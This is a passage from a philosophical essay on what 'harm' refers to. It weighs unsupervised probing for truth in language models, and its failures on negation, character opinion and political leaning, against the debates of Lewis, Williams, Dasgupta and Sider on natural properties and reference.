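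In 2022 Collin Burns and others introduced *contrast-consistent search*. It takes a yes-or-no question and produces two statements, one answering yes and the other no. A *probe*, which is a simple classifier applied to the model's internal representations, gives the statements probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

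averaged over many questions. The first term penalises the probe for treating a statement and its opposite inconsistently, and the second penalises it for hedging. Nobody has to tell the probe which answers are correct.

A perfect truth detector scores zero on this formula, but so does any other rule that confidently chooses one answer to each question, such as "yes if the question mentions a banana". Putnam raised the same difficulty about interpretation. Consistency alone doesn't pick out truth, so the result depends on which rules are easy to find in the network. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) found that such methods return whatever feature is most prominent. In some tests, this was the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt.

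More recent tests use more realistic material. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on pairs of solutions to maths problems, one correct and one incorrect. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. They also tested the methods on politicians' statements, labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, the answers from nearly all the methods matched political leaning better than accuracy.

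Canavan and colleagues' most relevant test for value words mixed mathematical solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method would give middling scores to claims that have no agreed answer. Instead, the scores for political claims varied almost as much as those for mathematics, even with methods that were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture is artificial, and their models, from the Llama 3.1 family, are now old. But a detector is meant to be used on claims people disagree about, and these methods scored such claims confidently without indicating whether they had correct answers.

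Probes can also learn the wrong property when people do supply the answers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer of the model onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind. But on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers four to ten gave the wrong answer nearly every time, as we would expect if they tracked whether the city belongs to the country and ignored the word "not". Being true and naming a matching city and country coincide in the original sentences but not in the negated ones, much as the two candidates for "harm" coincide for broken legs but not for patents.

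In the middle layers, the probes generalised to negated sentences, so the model apparently computes something closer to truth there. Findings differ on how general this is. Poulis and colleagues found that good directions for arithmetic appear in later layers than those for simple facts, and that telling the model to assess correctness changes the directions. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that the directions for correct answers to different tasks are nearly at right angles, which would explain why a probe for one task often fails on another. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the directions for affirmative sentences and for truth in general become more alike as models become more capable. If that trend continues, larger models could have one direction for truth across many subjects.

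Better search methods may help too. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compares the options within a multiple-choice question, so that features of the question as a whole cancel out. The method normally uses the model's own correct answers as labels, but a version without labels finds a similar direction. This answers part of Farquhar and colleagues' worry, but the direction could still track some other feature that correct options tend to share, such as being what most people would say.

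In all these studies, researchers could tell which property a probe had learned because they had the right answers. They knew that Paris is not in Australia, and they had separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Nobody has a list of correct answers about harm in new cases. If a search for harm instead found the property "what people complain about", it would pass every test we could set with familiar examples, and we couldn't show that it was wrong about the firm without first deciding what "harm" means.

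### Natural properties or human classifications

A language model learns about harm almost entirely from what people have written. The properties it represents simply could therefore reflect how people classify events rather than real similarities among them. This might not be a defect for a theory of meaning. *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference* (Williams 2010) considers a *parochial* version of eligibility, which keeps Lewis's theory but replaces the canonical language with an ordinary one, such as English. A property is then eligible if it has a short definition in English, however long its definition in physics. Being a shoe becomes highly eligible, without any need to define shoes in terms of quarks.

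We could go further and use a model's features as the basic vocabulary. Williams's objections to English also apply to this proposal, some more strongly.

The choice of English is arbitrary. Williams notes that sporks would be eligible if we used the English of 2000, which has the word "spork", but not if we used the English of 1900. If we use a model instead, we also have to choose the training data, architecture, layer and method of extracting features, and a different random seed can change many of the features.

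The theory is also meant to explain reference without presupposing it, but English contains the words "refers" and "true". Williams proposes deleting such words from the measuring language. Deleting the corresponding features from a model would be much harder, because nobody has a complete list of what its features respond to. Even if they were deleted, the model would still have learned from people whose words already had meanings.

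A further objection is that the theory predicts too little. If English has the single word "mass", we learn only that "mass" refers to mass. With Lewis's version, we could learn something about what earlier physicists meant by the word, since their usage didn't distinguish the mass of a body at rest from a quantity that grows with its speed. Similarly, if a model has one feature that follows the use of the word "harm", we learn only that "harm" refers to whatever that feature tracks. A model with separate features for two things "harm" might refer to would be more informative, but we would then need a reason to prefer one of them.

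Williams's other examples concern speakers who classify things differently from us. Suppose the French applied "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green". A theory that measured eligibility in English would tend to make "vert" refer to green, against French usage. A model trained mostly on English text could impose English boundaries in the same way, and it could also override the usage of the community that uses "harm" for the *before* candidate. Williams also imagines Ectoplasmians, whose world is made of stuff we have no words for. We have no reason to expect a language built around our surroundings to give good results for theirs. New technologies raise a milder version of this problem, and they are where we most need help with the word "harm".

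Williams thinks the proposal can be repaired. Besides deleting words like "refers", we would add words for neighbouring properties, so that "green" had no advantage over slightly bluer shades, and remove words that rest on confusions. The remaining choice between languages would be a convention, like driving on the left. The repaired version also gives a sensible account of "mass". The best revision of English distinguishes the two quantities the word could refer to and gives the word to the one that explains more. On this account, earlier physicists were talking about that quantity.

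How to carry out this revision for "harm" is less clear. A revised language would distinguish the two candidates. But physicists can ask which kind of mass appears in the best explanations, whereas people want a concept of harm for deciding whom to blame, what to compensate and what to prevent. The *otherwise* candidate suits compensation, and the *before* candidate is better for blaming the first poisoner. Deciding which use matters more requires a moral judgment that a list of features doesn't supply.

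We also risk counting the same evidence twice. A model trained on human text can provide excellent evidence about usage, since its training data contains far more examples of "harm" than any linguist has seen. But if we count the model's classifications as evidence of usage and the simplicity of the feature behind them as evidence of eligibility, we use the same body of text to support both factors that Lewis balances.

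### Why follow either ranking?

So far we have assumed that if a property is more natural, we have a reason to prefer it. Shamik Dasgupta challenged this in 2018. We can call a property *shmatural* if it stands to the natural properties as grue stands to green, and define "shmeference" so that it favours shmatural properties as Lewis's reference favours natural ones. Dasgupta asks why anyone should care about naturalness and reference instead of shmaturalness and shmeference. Replying that science should seek laws stated in natural terms doesn't answer him, because science also "shmould" seek laws stated in shmatural terms. Dasgupta doesn't recommend preferring shmatural properties. He thinks our preference for natural properties comes from facts about us, which would mean that it isn't objective in the way Lewis's followers want.

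Sider replies that a rival meaning doesn't always make a claim less objective. Some bars call any drink in a V-shaped glass a martini, but purists don't. Whether an "appletini" is a martini is not an objective question, because "martini" could have served much the same purpose with either meaning, and neither is more natural. Now suppose that Mars contains exactly one atom of lithium, and that "lithium-minus" applies to all lithium except that atom. "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant lithium-minus, but it is still objectively true because lithium-minus is a much less natural property. On Sider's account, a sentence fails to be objective only if its truth value changes under another meaning that could serve the same purpose and is at least as natural. "Science should seek laws" is objective by this test, because what science "shmould" do is far less natural than what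 it should do.

The reply uses naturalness to defend the importance of naturalness, and someone who preferred shmaturalness could give a parallel defence. Sider accepts this and doesn't expect to persuade Dasgupta. He aims to show that a person who already believes in natural properties can resist the challenge, and the reply seems to show that.

Sider's reply doesn't carry over to a ranking based on what is simple for a network. Suppose the *before* candidate is simpler for one network and the *otherwise* candidate is simpler for another. Their rankings then put different candidates first, as machine A's and machine B's did with green and grue. Sider can break the tie between natural and shmatural properties because he holds that the world itself has a structure. Someone who relies on a network can give that reply only after showing that the network's ranking follows that structure.

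Sider's account also applies to "harm". "Breaking the stranger's leg harmed him" is true on both candidate meanings, so its objectivity doesn't depend on the choice between them. "The firm harmed people by burying the patent" is true on the *otherwise* candidate and false on the *before* candidate. A community could use either candidate to complain, apologise and demand compensation. If the two are also about equally natural, the sentence about the firm is not objective, and whether to call the firm's action harm is more like the question about appletinis than the one about lithium. A large enough difference in naturalness would change this, but a difference of a few symbols, which another choice of connectives could reverse, is presumably not enough.

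Even a large difference might not be a good guide to extending the word. Sider's defence concerns the aims of science, and he says that nothing he has argued rules out moral properties being less natural than economic ones. He can also point out that the world contains many true and simple generalisations about natural properties, and that people who look for them tend to find them. We have no comparable test of success for "harm". If physics somehow showed that the *before* candidate was much more natural, we might conclude that the firm had not, strictly speaking, harmed anyone. But people would still lack the better memories they could have had, and a legislature could reasonably decide to compensate them under some other name.
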